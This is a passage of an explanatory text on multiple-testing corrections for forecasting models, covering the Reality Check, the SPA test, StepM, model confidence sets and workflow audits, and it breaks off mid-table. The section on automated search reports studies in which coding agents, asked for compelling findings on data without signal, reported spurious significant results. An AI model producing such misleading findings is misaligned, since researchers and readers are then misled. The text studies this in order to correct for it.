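White's Reality Check treats every model as though it performed as well as the benchmark, even a model that does much worse. Peter Hansen's *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005) showed that adding poor models to a search can therefore keep the test from detecting a good one.

Suppose a model's average loss differential is 2.5 standard errors above zero, which gives a p-value of 0.006 if the researcher tries no other model. The researcher then adds models that are equally noisy, independent of the first and much worse than the benchmark. None of their averages comes near the first model's, so the observed statistic stays the same. But recentring makes each added model's resampled average vary around zero, as if the model were tied with the benchmark, so any of them can produce the largest value in a resample. With nine such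 models the Reality Check's p-value is 0.06, with 99 it is 0.46, and with 999 it is above 0.99. Corradi and Distaso (2010), in *Multiple forecast model evaluation*, note that enough poor models can reduce the test's power to zero. A search over network designs easily produces poor models because some settings train badly.

Hansen's test for superior predictive ability (SPA) keeps White's null hypothesis that no model beats the benchmark but changes the test statistic and the treatment of bad models.

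### Dividing by the standard error

The Reality Check compares raw averages, so the noisiest models largely determine its threshold. Hansen divides each average by its estimated standard error, which statisticians call studentising:

$$T = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_k \frac{\sqrt n\,\bar d_k}{\hat\omega_k}\Big\}.$$

Here $\hat\omega_k^2$ estimates the variance of $\sqrt n\,\bar d_k$ and allows for correlation over time, so each term is a Diebold-Mariano statistic for one model. $T$ is zero when no model beats the benchmark in the data.

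Hansen illustrates the gain from studentising with two models. Model 1 ties with the benchmark, and its scaled average $\sqrt n\,\bar d_1$ has a standard deviation of 2. Model 2 is better than the benchmark, and its scaled average has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. In the Reality Check, the noise in model 1 puts the 5% threshold at about 3.3, which model 2 rarely reaches. Studentising lowers the threshold to about 1.96, which model 2 exceeds about half the time, and raises the power of the test from about 15% to about 53%.

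Studentising can also lower power. If all the averages have the same standard error, dividing by its true value would not change the test's result, but dividing by estimates adds noise. Hansen thought this case was unlikely to matter in practice.

### Which models count as ties

Under the null hypothesis, each model's true advantage $\mu_k$ is zero or negative. White's resamples assume that all of them are zero. Hansen's resamples assume

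$$\hat\mu_k = \begin{cases} \bar d_k & \text{if } \sqrt n\,\bar d_k/\hat\omega_k \le -\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A model counts as truly worse than the benchmark if its studentised average is below the threshold, and as tied with the benchmark otherwise. The threshold is −1.75 for 100 observations, −1.85 for 250 and −1.97 for 1,000.

The threshold comes from the law of the iterated logarithm, which bounds how far an average can stray by chance as data accumulate. In the long run, a tied model's studentised average stays within about $\pm\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$. A truly worse model's studentised average falls in proportion to $\sqrt n$, so it eventually drops below the threshold and stays there. The rule therefore separates ties from worse models given enough data, but with 250 observations it still misclassifies a tied model about 3% of the time.

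Dropping every model with a negative average makes the test reject too often, because about half of all models that tie with the benchmark have a negative average by luck. Suppose 100 independent models all tie with the benchmark, and a researcher drops those with negative averages and tests the rest as if they were the whole search. The threshold is then right for the best of about 50 models, but the winner is the best of 100, so a test at the 5% level rejects nearly 10% of the time.

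Hansen's test never removes a model. A clearly bad model stays in the resamples, centred on its own negative average, and can still occasionally produce the largest value. Hansen stressed this because others had misquoted an earlier version of the paper as discarding poor models.

### The procedure and its three p-values

The SPA test works as follows:

1. Compute $\bar d_k$ and $\hat\omega_k$ for each model, and then $T$.
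2. Set $\hat\mu_k$ for each model by the rule above.
3. Redraw the evaluation days with the stationary bootstrap, using the same days for every model, and compute the resampled averages $\bar d^*_k$.
4. Compute
$$T^* = \max\Big\{0,\ \max_k \frac{\sqrt n\,(\bar d^*_k - \bar d_k + \hat\mu_k)}{\hat\omega_k}\Big\}.$$
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 $B$ times, and compute the p-value by comparing $T$ with the values of $T^*$, as in the Reality Check.

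Other thresholds in step 2 are also valid in large samples. An earlier version of Hansen's paper used $-\tfrac14 n^{1/4}$, which is about −1.0 for 250 observations instead of −1.85, and a different threshold can give a different p-value. Hansen therefore proposed three p-values from the same resamples:

- The upper p-value sets every $\hat\mu_k$ to zero, as White did. It is too high when some models are worse than the benchmark.
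- The consistent p-value uses the threshold, and it approaches the correct value as the data grow.
- The lower p-value sets $\hat\mu_k$ to $\bar d_k$ for every model with a negative average. It is too low when several models tie with the benchmark, however much data there is.

A large gap between the lower and upper p-values is a sign that the search included poor models.

In the eight-day example, model 1 has an average of 0.15 and a studentised average of 1.85, while model 2 has 0.20 and 1.57. Model 1 is therefore the best model in the SPA test, but model 2 was the best in the Reality Check. When days are drawn independently, model 1 reaches 1.85 in 632,539 of the 16.8 million possible resamples and model 2 does so in 472,109. The two never reach it in the same resample, so the p-value is 6.6%, compared with 6.7% for the Reality Check.

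The Reality Check's p-value rises to at least 36% if we add a third model that ties with the benchmark on four days and loses by 2 on the other four. This model's average is −1, but its recentred average reaches 0.20 in 93 of every 256 resamples. Its studentised average is −2.83, below the threshold of −1.21 for eight observations, so the SPA test leaves the model centred on −1. Its resampled average can then never be positive, and the consistent p-value stays at 6.6%. The upper p-value is between 6.6% and 10.1%, depending on which days the third model loses.

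Software can mishandle the case where no model beats the benchmark. $T$ is then zero and the p-value should be 1. Gogas found that 4Cast Lab had counted only resampled values strictly above $T$. When all the models are clearly bad, most resampled values are exactly zero, so the program reported a p-value close to zero. In two simulated designs where no model could beat the benchmark, this error made the test reject the null hypothesis for 22% and 32% of the datasets.

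Nested models are a bigger problem for the SPA test than for the Reality Check. Corradi and Distaso point out that White's theory requires only one model's loss differential to keep a positive variance in large samples, whereas Hansen's requires this of every model, because the SPA statistic divides by each model's standard error. A network that contains the benchmark as a special case can violate this condition unless the researcher freezes its weights or uses rolling windows.

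### Simulations and US inflation

Hansen simulated searches over 1,000 models with 200 evaluation periods. The table shows the power of four tests at the 5% level when one model beat the benchmark by an average of 0.28 a period, about five standard errors. The other 999 models ranged from matching the benchmark to trailing it by the amount in the first column.

| Worst model's true disadvantage per period | Reality Check | Threshold rule only | Studentising only | SPA test (both) |
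|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.9% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| 0.14 | 11.7% | 12.5% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| 0.35 | 1.7% | 3.6% | 89.7% | 93.9% |
| 0.71 | 0.5% | 6.4% | 89.2% | 95.8% |

As the other models get worse, the Reality Check loses almost all its power to detect the good model, while the SPA test's power hardly changes. Most of the difference comes from studentising. Hansen's design favours studentising because it also makes the worse models noisier.

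When all 1,000 models tied with the benchmark, the SPA test rejected 6.2% of the time, slightly too often, and the Reality Check 4.7%. When the best model tied and the others were up to 0.71 worse, the SPA test rejected only 0.4% of the time. Corradi and Distaso explain that the test remains cautious because its threshold identifies only clearly bad models, so a model one standard error worse than the benchmark still usually counts as a tie. They also stress that the SPA test is not always more powerful than the Reality Check.

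Gogas compared the SPA test and the Reality Check on ten machine-learning models, including a neural network, with 60 months of evaluation data and 100 simulated datasets per design. When the series was a random walk, the SPA test rejected the null in 1% of the datasets in one design and 5% in another, and the Reality Check rejected it in none. When one predictor explained 30% of the variance of the monthly changes, the SPA test detected the predictability 43% of the time and the Reality Check never did. When the predictor explained 5%, the SPA test detected it 9% of the time.

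Hansen used the SPA test to compare a large number of regression forecasts of annual US inflation with a no-change benchmark. Hansen found the benchmark inferior to the regressions. The best performers had the structure of a Phillips curve, which links inflation to unemployment or other measures of slack in the economy. The test does not show that these models are truly better than the other regressions, because it compares each model only with the benchmark.

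In Gogas's test on US unemployment from 2010 to 2025, correcting for the number of models compared changed the conclusion. At a twelve-month horizon, gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, had a root mean squared error 19% below the no-change forecast's. But across all ten models, the SPA p-value was 0.12 and the Reality Check p-value was 0.66, so neither test rejected the no-change benchmark at the 10% level.

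### Naming the winners

A rejection by the Reality Check or the SPA test supports a claim about one model, the one with the largest statistic. A forecaster who wants to average several good models needs to know which others also beat the benchmark. Romano and Wolf (2005), in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping*, developed a procedure, often called StepM, that tests each model's null hypothesis and controls the family-wise error rate. It improves on the Reality Check as Holm's procedure improves on Bonferroni's:

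| | Assumes the worst dependence between models | Estimates the dependence from the data |
|---|---|---|
| One threshold | Bonferroni | Reality Check, SPA test |
| Threshold recalculated after rejections | Holm | StepM |

The procedure works as follows:

1. Redraw the evaluation days $B$ times, using the same days for every model.
2. In each resample, find the largest recentred average among the models still in play. Take the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold.
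3. Reject the null hypothesis for every model whose observed average exceeds the threshold, and take these models out of play.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the remaining models until a round produces no rejections.

Suppose a researcher tests ten independent models whose studentised averages are 4.10, 3.20, 2.70, 2.50, 2.41 and five values below 1.5. The first threshold is 2.57, and three models exceed it. With those three removed, the threshold for the remaining seven falls to 2.44, and the fourth model passes. With six left it is 2.39, and the fifth model passes. The threshold for the last five is 2.32, which none of them reaches. A test with a single threshold would have selected only the first three models.

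Recalculating the threshold does not raise the error rate, for much the same reason as in Holm's procedure. Until the first false rejection, the set being tested still includes all the useless models, so the threshold is at least as high as one calculated from them alone.

Romano and Wolf recommend studentising where possible. They recompute the standard error in every resample, whereas Hansen uses the standard error from the original data throughout. Studentising made a large difference when Romano and Wolf compared 105 hedge funds with the risk-free interest rate over 147 months, from January 1992 to March 2004. The largest standard error of a fund's average was 22 times the smallest. Using raw averages, they identified no fund as beating the risk-free rate. With studentising, they identified six in the first round and a seventh in the second, none of which had been among the ten funds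 with the highest raw averages.

The first threshold must have been between 5.24, the studentised average of the best fund that failed the first round, and 5.29, that of the worst fund that passed. A Bonferroni correction with the normal distribution would have required only about 3.3. The threshold estimated from the data was higher because resampled standard errors vary a lot when the history is short and the returns are correlated over time. The tested family contained only funds with a complete record over the 12 years, so it excluded those that closed.

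Bad models also raise the threshold in StepM. *The Reality Check and StepM Proceedure* (2014), a set of lecture slides, gives an example with one tied model and one that is five standard errors worse than the benchmark. The 5% threshold is 1.95, although 1.645 would be enough because the bad model has practically no chance of winning. Using Hansen's rule for $\hat\mu_k$ in step 2 removes most of this excess.

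*The Romano-Wolf Multiple Hypothesis Correction in Stata* describes the method as considerably more powerful than the Bonferroni and Holm corrections. A researcher who can tolerate a few false winners can instead control the probability of at least $l$ false rejections, which lowers the threshold for rejection.

In large samples, a researcher can be 95% confident that every model on StepM's list beats the benchmark. Other models may also beat it, but there may be too little data to show this. The list does not rank the models on it. *Avoiding Backtesting Overfitting by Covariance-Penalties* (Koshiyama and Firoozye, 2019) describes models rejected in the same round as a group that tends to perform similarly, and better than the next group. StepM tests neither claim. In the example with ten models, models 3 and 4 were rejected in different rounds, although their studentised averages were only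 0.2 apart.

### Model confidence sets

Sometimes there is no natural benchmark, or the question is which of several networks to use. Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason proposed a method for these cases in *The Model Confidence Set* (2011). It starts with all the candidates and repeatedly removes the worst until the differences in performance among the rest are no longer statistically significant.

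Let $\bar L_i$ be model $i$'s average loss and $s_{ij}$ the estimated standard error of $\bar L_i - \bar L_j$. One version of the method works as follows:

1. Compute the largest studentised difference between any two remaining models,
$$T_R = \max_{i,j} \frac{|\bar L_i - \bar L_j|}{s_{ij}}.$$
2. Compute the same maximum in each resample, after subtracting the observed difference from each resampled difference. The p-value is the share of resampled maxima at least as large as $T_R$.
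3. If the p-value is below $\alpha$, remove the model with the largest studentised loss relative to some other model, and return to step 1.
4. Otherwise stop. The remaining models form the model confidence set.

Suppose three networks have average losses of 1.00, 1.03 and 1.10, and every difference has a standard error of 0.03. The largest studentised difference is $0.10/0.03 = 3.33$. If the three networks were equally good, this maximum would exceed 2.34 only 5% of the time, so the model confidence set procedure removes the third network. The other two differ by one standard error, which gives a p-value of 0.32, so both stay in the set.

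The method also gives each model a p-value, the largest p-value from any round up to and including the one that removes it. Hansen, Lunde and Nason give an example in which the first seven rounds have p-values of 0.01, 0.04, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.04 and 0.11. The third model's p-value is 0.04, not 0.02, because the method would have stopped before the third round at any level of 0.04 or less. With $\alpha = 0.05$ the method removes four models, and with $\alpha = 0.10$ it removes six.

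In large samples, the set contains all of the best models with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and the chance that it contains a worse one goes to zero. Errors do not add up over the repeated tests because, with enough data, the removal rule almost certainly picks a worse model while any remain. A false rejection can remove one of the best models only after all the worse ones are gone, and the chance of such a rejection is at most $\alpha$.

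The last remaining model has a p-value of 1 even if it is barely ahead, so a model's p-value is not the probability that it is the best. Membership of the set is weak evidence that a model is good, because uninformative data leave many models in it, as Koshiyama and Firoozye note. In Gogas's unemployment study, all ten models stayed in the 90% set at every horizon, including a linear regression whose root mean squared error six months ahead was 35% higher than that of the no-change forecast. On 59 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, the 90% set for one-month forecasts contained an average of 4.6 of the ten models.

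If a researcher includes the no-change forecast among the candidates and it stays in the model confidence set, the data are not enough to distinguish it from the best model. The method requires the loss difference between every pair of models to have positive variance, so a network that contains the no-change forecast as a special case raises the same problem as in the SPA test.

Corradi and Distaso propose a simpler rule that needs no bootstrap. It removes any model that loses to another by more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors, where $n$ is the number of observations. As $n$ grows, the chances of removing a best model and of keeping a worse one both go to zero. But the threshold does not depend on the number of models, which matters in samples of ordinary size. With 250 observations and 20 equally good, independent models, the rule wrongly removes at least one model in more than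 90% of samples.

### Hybrid and conditional tests

Kyungchul Song proposed a hybrid test in 2012 to detect some kinds of superior forecasts that the Reality Check and the SPA test often miss. It rejects if either of two statistics is large. The first is the largest studentised average, as in the upper version of the SPA test. The second is the smaller of the best model's margin over the benchmark and the benchmark's margin over the worst model.

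Kim (2021) showed in *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* that the hybrid test can reject a true null hypothesis far too often. Its resamples assume that every model ties with the benchmark. White could justify this assumption as the case that makes a false rejection most likely, but that is not true for the smaller-of-two statistic. Suppose one model ties and another is clearly worse. The benchmark's margin over the worse model is huge, so the smaller number is the tied model's studentised average. In the resamples, both numbers are modest, and the smaller one rarely gets large. The threshold is therefore only about 1.22, and a tied model exceeds it by chance 11.2% of the time in a test at the 5% level.

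In Kim's simulations with 200 observations, the hybrid test's error rate at the 5% level was 14.9% when 45 of 50 models tied with the benchmark and 16.2% when 90 of 100 did. Kim suggests that these excess rejections may explain some of the power others had reported for the test. Treating models that did clearly worse than the benchmark as truly worse, much as Hansen does, reduced the error rate to about 3% in both cases.

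Kim also points out that the theory behind the tests by White, Hansen and Song holds the true advantages fixed as the sample grows. It does not guarantee that, at a given sample size, the error rate stays below 5% for every possible set of advantages. Kim's repaired test does not meet this stricter standard either.

All these tests compare average losses over the whole evaluation period. Suppose a network's squared loss is 0.2 lower than the benchmark's in turbulent months and 0.2 higher in calm ones. If the two kinds of month are equally common, the network's average advantage is zero, and the SPA test has nothing to detect. Jia Li, Zhipeng Liao and Rogier Quaedvlieg extended the test to such cases in *Conditional Superior Predictive Ability* (2021). Their null hypothesis is that the benchmark's expected loss is no higher than any competitor's at any value of a variable known in advance,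 such as recent volatility. For each competitor, the test estimates how far the benchmark's expected loss exceeds the competitor's as a function of that variable, and it rejects if any of these curves rises above zero by more than chance would explain.

The null hypothesis of Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg suits unpredictable series better than the stricter one of Giacomini and White. It remains true for such a series because the benchmark is never worse than the network, whereas the stricter hypothesis is false whenever the network's forecast differs from a benchmark of zero.

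A researcher can build a confidence set for the method that is best in every state by treating each model in turn as the benchmark and keeping those the test does not reject. Such a method may not exist, since one network may be best in turbulent months and another in calm ones. The conditional test searches over states as well as models, and it estimates each part of a curve mainly from periods in similar states, so detecting an advantage confined to turbulent months takes many turbulent months. Each state variable the researcher tries also adds to the search.

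## When the number of models tried is unknown

Bonferroni's correction requires the number of models scored on the evaluation data, and the Reality Check, the SPA test and StepM require every model's loss differentials. Published papers rarely supply either. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with large language models, 75 of which tested a trading strategy. Of those 75, 39 did not discuss how many alternatives had been tried. Another 23 gave a count, but 13 of those counts were the number of random seeds for a single configuration. Only seven of the 75 adjusted a result for the search. The papers came from one curated collection, so the shares may differ elsewhere.

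### How models drop off the list

Some models go uncounted because nobody thinks of them as separate models. A researcher who trains a network, sees a poor evaluation score, fixes a bug in the code and trains it again has scored two networks but will report only one.

Early stopping on the evaluation data leaves many more models uncounted. Each pass through the training data changes the weights, so a researcher who stops at the pass with the lowest evaluation loss may have chosen the best of 50 networks. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that stopping this way raised the score on 76% of 2,047 datasets, though the average gain was only 0.008 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

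According to *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025), researchers in several well-known forecasting papers also chose settings by "peeking" at the test data. One such setting is the look-back length, the number of past values a network sees. The 2025 paper's first experiments did this too, but in a second set the look-back length was chosen on separate validation data.

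Models tried by other people are harder to count. Anyone who tests a network on the S&P 500 today has read about methods that worked on the same prices. Pretrained models add to the problem, because their makers may have trained them on the test series. *It's TIME* (2026) points out that public forecasting datasets circulate in different versions and under different names, so this overlap is easy to create by accident and hard to detect.

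Automated search makes it easy to run many trials without recording them. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave simulated data with no true effects to four coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own analysis code. When asked for a compelling finding, the agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this did not solve the problem because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

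Readers cannot tell from the finished report how many models were tried, either. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas often reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and 86% of their reports passed an independent AI review of their methods.

There is some evidence that tuning on test data does less harm than this suggests. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, compared tuning on test data with tuning on validation data for image and language tasks. Test-set tuning inflated the scores but hardly changed the ranking of the models. That is reassuring when all the models are tuned the same way, but not when a network is compared with a no-change forecast, which has no settings to tune, because all of the inflation then favours the network.

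### Correcting for five models out of a hundred

Suppose a researcher tries five network architectures with 20 settings each, keeps the setting with the best evaluation score for each architecture, and publishes five models. A Bonferroni correction for five tests sets the threshold at 0.01. If all 100 networks are useless, independent and equally noisy, the chance that at least one published model passes is

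$$1 - 0.99^{100} = 63\%.$$

Running the Reality Check or the SPA test on the five published models gives nearly the same error rate, because the resamples contain only those five.

Different settings of one architecture usually give similar forecasts, which lowers the error rate. If the 20 test statistics within each architecture have a correlation of 0.9, the rate falls to about 17%, still more than three times the intended 5%.

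### Sharing seeds and running maxima

White's recursion lets researchers keep a shared record and continue one another's searches by sharing the running maxima and the random seed. White notes that they must also share the evaluation period, the restart probability, the number of resamples and the random number generator.

The recursion also lets two teams work at the same time without disclosing their models. To merge their searches, they take the larger of their two observed maxima and, for each resample, the larger of their two resampled maxima.

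The proposal requires all the researchers to agree on one loss function and one evaluation period. When a new year of data arrives, the redrawn days change, so someone has to score every earlier model again. Nobody can check that researchers submitted their unsuccessful models, because nobody can identify the models from the maxima. A team with a significant result also has to accept that its p-value may rise after publication as others add models. The maxima are also not enough for StepM, which needs each model's resampled averages.

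### When a complete list is not enough

Even a complete record of the models tried can be insufficient to correct for the search if the researcher designs later models in response to earlier scores. Suppose a researcher scores 101 forecasters that toss coins to predict the market's direction over 250 days, reverses the calls of every forecaster that was right less than half the time, and then takes a majority vote. The vote will be right on about 69% of the same 250 days, which is six standard deviations above half, but it will be right only half the time on new days.

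With the vote added, the list has 102 models. A Bonferroni correction for that many requires about 3.3 standard deviations, which the vote easily exceeds. The Reality Check would also reject the null hypothesis. Both methods treat the vote as a model that existed before the evaluation, but the list omits the other votes the researcher would have built from different outcomes.

Nikolopoulos (2026) argues in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* that the number of models tried is usually unknown in machine learning. The Reality Check and the SPA test assume that the researcher knows this number, but in adaptive search it is often "implicit, effectively infinite, or obfuscated". Nikolopoulos still recommends these tests for final reporting but adds an earlier check that doesn't require the number.

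### Auditing the whole workflow on data without signal

The check runs the complete workflow, from preparing the inputs to choosing the model and placing trades, on artificial series that offer no real profit. Any regular success there must come from the workflow itself. Nikolopoulos uses five kinds of series:

- independent, normally distributed returns
- returns that switch between calm and turbulent periods
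- returns with gradual volatility clustering
- returns driven by a common market factor, with no extra gain for skill
- returns that seem to reverse from day to day because recorded prices bounce between the buying and selling price, a pattern that traders cannot exploit

The fifth kind is predictable on paper, and it catches workflows that assume trades at prices nobody could have obtained.

Nikolopoulos first measured the effect of search by picking the best of several useless strategies on one stretch of data and scoring it on a later stretch. The simulations used 2,520 days, and a strategy counted as significant if its average return was more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

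| Strategies searched | Winner significant on the search data | Winner's average distance from zero, search data (standard errors) | Same, later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 40.2% | 1.90 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 92.3% | 2.52 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 2.79 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 3.48 | 0.80 |

The later data are safe however long the search, provided the search never touches them.

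Even when the models tried are highly correlated, testing the winner on the search data can be misleading. Nikolopoulos tuned 400 versions of a boosted-tree model whose results were so similar that a formula based on their correlations gave an effective count of about three independent trials. Three independent trials would produce a significant winner about 14% of the time, but the tuned model was significant in 88% of simulations on the search data and 4.7% on later data.

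The audit distinguishes leaks from searches. A strategy with access to the next day's return was significant on later data in every simulation. A strategy that bet on reversals showed no problem on most of the artificial series but was significant every time on the series with bouncing prices. A search through 100 random predictors was significant on the search data more than 99% of the time but on later data only 5% to 6% of the time, so the audit did not flag it. To flag such searches, Nikolopoulos checks whether the gap between the winning predictor's statistics on the search data and the later data is larger than the same search would produce on data without signal.

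Nikolopoulos defines the threshold for failing the audit as a percentile of the workflow's own results on the artificial series. Under that definition, a workflow that leaks future prices would have a very high threshold and could pass. To classify workflows in the simulations, Nikolopoulos instead took the thresholds from a strategy that trades at random, and those thresholds do catch leaks.

A strategy that works can also have trouble passing on real data. In one simulation, part of each day's return carried over to the next day, but only after a large move. When 25% carried over after moves of more than one standard deviation, the method detected the pattern every time. When 5% carried over after moves of more than three standard deviations, it detected the pattern 4.8% of the time, which is what chance alone would give.

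### Testing the rules that accept a strategy

Many automated research systems check each strategy against a fixed set of rules before adopting it. A high rejection rate does not show that such rules work, since rejecting strategies at random would also produce one. Zheng (2026), in *On the Boundary of Admission Gates*, tested a set of these rules on simulated datasets of 40 strategies, five of which had a true extra return. Selection used 322 days of data.

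The rules required a strategy to make money in at least three of four sub-periods, remain profitable without its five best days, have enough observations, and pass a deflated Sharpe ratio test, which compares its Sharpe ratio with the best one that luck would produce in a given number of trials. Zheng compared three methods: always adopting the strategy with the highest Sharpe ratio, adopting the best strategy that passed all the rules, and deciding at random whether to adopt the first method's choice, with adoption as frequent as under the rules.

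| Strength of true signal (standard errors over the selection period) | False adoptions, search alone | Runs in which the rules adopted a strategy | False share of those adoptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 59.0% | 1.7% | 40% |
| 1.44 | 24.3% | 4.7% | 0% |
| 2.87 | 1.0% | 60.3% | 0% |
| 5.74 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The rules avoided false adoptions mainly by accepting very few strategies. With a signal of 1.44 standard errors, the search alone found a true strategy in about 76% of runs, but the rules accepted one in less than 5%. With a signal of 2.87 standard errors, the search alone was right in 99% of runs, but the rules rejected every strategy in 40%.

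Zheng writes that the rules cut false adoptions to zero when signals were weak, but in the table 40% of adoptions were false at the weakest signal. That figure rests on about seven adoptions in 400 runs, too few to tell us much. The random control was wrong every time at that signal strength, which is also due to small numbers, since it copies choices that are wrong 59% of the time. The evidence is better at a signal strength of 1.44 standard errors, where the rules made about 19 adoptions and none was false. Random choices from the same search would do that well about once in 200 attempts.

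Zheng's most useful result came from first applying the rules, by mistake, to each strategy's total return instead of its return above the market's. In those data, the market's daily standard deviation was 2.1% and that of the strategy-specific part was only 0.7%, so the market's movements hid the signal. The deflated Sharpe ratio test then rejected every true strategy, even at a strength of four standard errors, and the output looked the same as if no strategy were any good.

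Every dataset in the study contained true signals, so the study does not measure how often the rules adopt something when nothing is predictable. Zheng also gave the deflated Sharpe ratio test the correct number of trials. A team that does not know how many trials it ran would have to guess.

### A gold strategy with p = 0.000

Singha, Aguilera-Toste and Lahiri (2025), in *Forecast-to-Fill*, describe a strategy that buys gold futures when smoothed prices are rising. They report a Sharpe ratio of 2.88 after costs over 2,793 days from 2015 to 2025. They applied the SPA test, with 800 resamples, to 64 combinations of the amount of smoothing, the length of the momentum window and the threshold for buying, and report $p = 0.000$.

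With 800 resamples, the smallest possible p-value is $1/801 = 0.00125$, so the test supports neither a p-value of 0.000 nor the paper's later statement that $p < 0.001$.

The p-value accounts for luck in choosing among those 64 settings, but not in choosing the rest of the design, which includes the weights on trend and momentum, two rules for cutting losses, the 30-day limit on holding a position, the fraction of the theoretically optimal bet used, and the minimum position size. Singha and colleagues say they fixed the parameters on training data before each test window, but readers cannot tell how many versions of the whole design they tried.

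Unrecorded search is still unlikely to explain a Sharpe ratio of 2.88, which over 11 years is about 9.6 standard errors above zero. Trying three options for each of those six other choices would have produced $3^6 \times 64 = 46{,}656$ designs, and a Bonferroni correction for that many requires only about 4.7 standard errors.

The number of models tried matters far more if the true Sharpe ratio is lower. The same paper's table of results under different trading costs gives a ratio of 0.94 at the baseline cost, while the text puts it above 2.5. A ratio of 0.94 is about 3.1 standard errors above zero, with a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.0009. Multiplying by 64 gives 0.058, so even the reported search would make the result non-significant under Bonferroni. At one and a half times the baseline cost, the ratio is slightly negative.

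The SPA test also cannot detect errors in timing. The ratio of 2.88 assumes trades at the same closing price that produced the signal, and trading a day later lowers it to 2.28. Zhang's companion paper, *Hard to Fool* (2026), cites a more extreme case from *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which describes a system that searches for trading strategies and records every trial. A strategy planted in that system used future prices, had a Sharpe ratio of 35, and passed two statistical corrections for search. Running the gold strategy's code on artificial prices would test for this kind of error.

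### What the remedies cost

A researcher who has no list of the models tried can rerun the whole search on null data, made with the shuffling or sign-flipping methods described earlier, and compare the real winner with the winners from the artificial series. All the evaluation data remain available for the test. The drawback is computing time. If a search trains 100 networks at a minute each, 19 artificial series take about 32 hours and 99 take about a week. The search must also be a program, because a researcher who tried a longer window after looking at a chart cannot repeat that decision on every artificial series.

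Coding agents are programs, so researchers can replay their choices. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on subsamples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. Their multiplier $\lambda$ is the frequency of that choice on subsamples where the analysis looks at least as significant as it did originally, divided by its frequency on all subsamples. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(p \le t \mid \text{chosen}) = \frac{P(\text{chosen} \mid p \le t)}{P(\text{chosen})}\, P(p \le t) = \lambda t,$$

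so multiplying the reported p-value by $\lambda$ corrects it. On data about immigration and support for welfare, one agent was 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis when the result was significant, although it had explicitly tried to limit its search. A reported p-value of 0.03 would become 0.073. In simulations the correction brought false rejections down to about 5%. It requires many agent runs, and it does not cover a person who rewrites the instructions after seeing the results.

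A researcher can search for a model in any way, recorded or not, as long as they keep the evaluation set sealed during the search and then use it once, to test one model. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) applies this procedure to a comparison of automated model-building tools that had originally selected models on the test data. The new comparison used a fifth of the training data for selection, then refitted the single best model and scored it once on the test data.

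Reserving data for a single final test removes the need to know how many models were tried, but it lowers statistical power. Suppose a researcher has 5,000 days of evaluation data and 100 independent networks, one of which is the perfect forecaster from the earlier power calculation, with 0.5% of the variance predictable. Testing all 100 on all the days with a Bonferroni correction detects that network about 21% of the time. If the researcher instead searches on the first half and reserves the second, the search selects the right network about 25% of the time, and that network then passes a single 5% test about 55% of the time. The overall chance of detection is about 14%, a third lower than with the Bonferroni correction.

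The test data must also be unseen by everyone who chooses the models. *TW3Cast* (2026) combines several pretrained forecasting models, with all settings chosen on the training part of the public benchmark GIFT-Eval and then frozen. The paper describes this protection as procedural, since the settings still depend on the benchmark's mix of series. A researcher who has already seen the S&P 500's history cannot use it as unseen test data.

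Pre-registration means publishing the models, data, loss function and test before seeing the results. It takes almost no computation and loses no data, but the researcher can no longer improve the design along the way. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists choices a plan should fix, such as the model version, the number of runs and the rules for excluding results, and warns about unreported pilot studies. For trading research, *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) adds that a log must include unsuccessful candidates, changes made after looking at returns and decisions to stop.

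Zhang's audit was itself pre-registered. Zhang reported that three of its five hypotheses failed and logged three changes made after the work began. One change corrected a script whose criterion for selecting papers was wrong and guaranteed a result of 100% for one hypothesis.

Pre-registering a test on old data does not rule out that the researcher had already looked at the data. Testing on future outcomes removes that doubt, but collecting enough of them takes a long time. If 0.5% of the variance were predictable and a single pre-registered network captured that part perfectly, it would have about a 14% chance of a significant result after one year of daily forecasts.

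## What the tests have found for neural networks

Since 2003, researchers have applied these tests to neural-network forecasts of exchange rates, shares, index futures and volatility. For returns, the networks have rarely beaten a no-predictability benchmark by more than chance would explain. Volatility is predictable, so simple models that already forecast it well are harder to beat than a no-predictability benchmark.

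### Five currencies and a Reality Check

Hong and Lee rejected the martingale hypothesis for all five currencies they studied, and then asked whether any model could use the pattern to forecast. They forecast weekly changes in the Canadian dollar, German mark, British pound, Japanese yen and French franc against the US dollar, one week ahead, with these models:

- a linear model with two past changes
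- a polynomial model, which adds powers of those changes up to the fourth
- a neural network with two past changes as inputs and five hidden units
- a varying-coefficient model, which is linear but has coefficients that depend on how far the exchange rate is from its 26-week average
- a combination of these four forecasts, with more weight on the models that had done better so far

The benchmark was the average past change. The tests of trading returns and direction also used a moving-average trading rule and a rule that predicts a rise every week.

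Hong and Lee refitted the models on a rolling window of 613 weeks and scored 612 forecasts, then did the same with a window of 817 weeks and 408 forecasts. The 408 forecast weeks are the last 408 of the 612, so the two sets of results overlap. They ran a Reality Check with 1,000 resamples for each currency and criterion. The table gives the p-value for the whole family of models, first for the 612 weeks and then for the 408.

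| Currency | Squared error | Absolute error | Trading return | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
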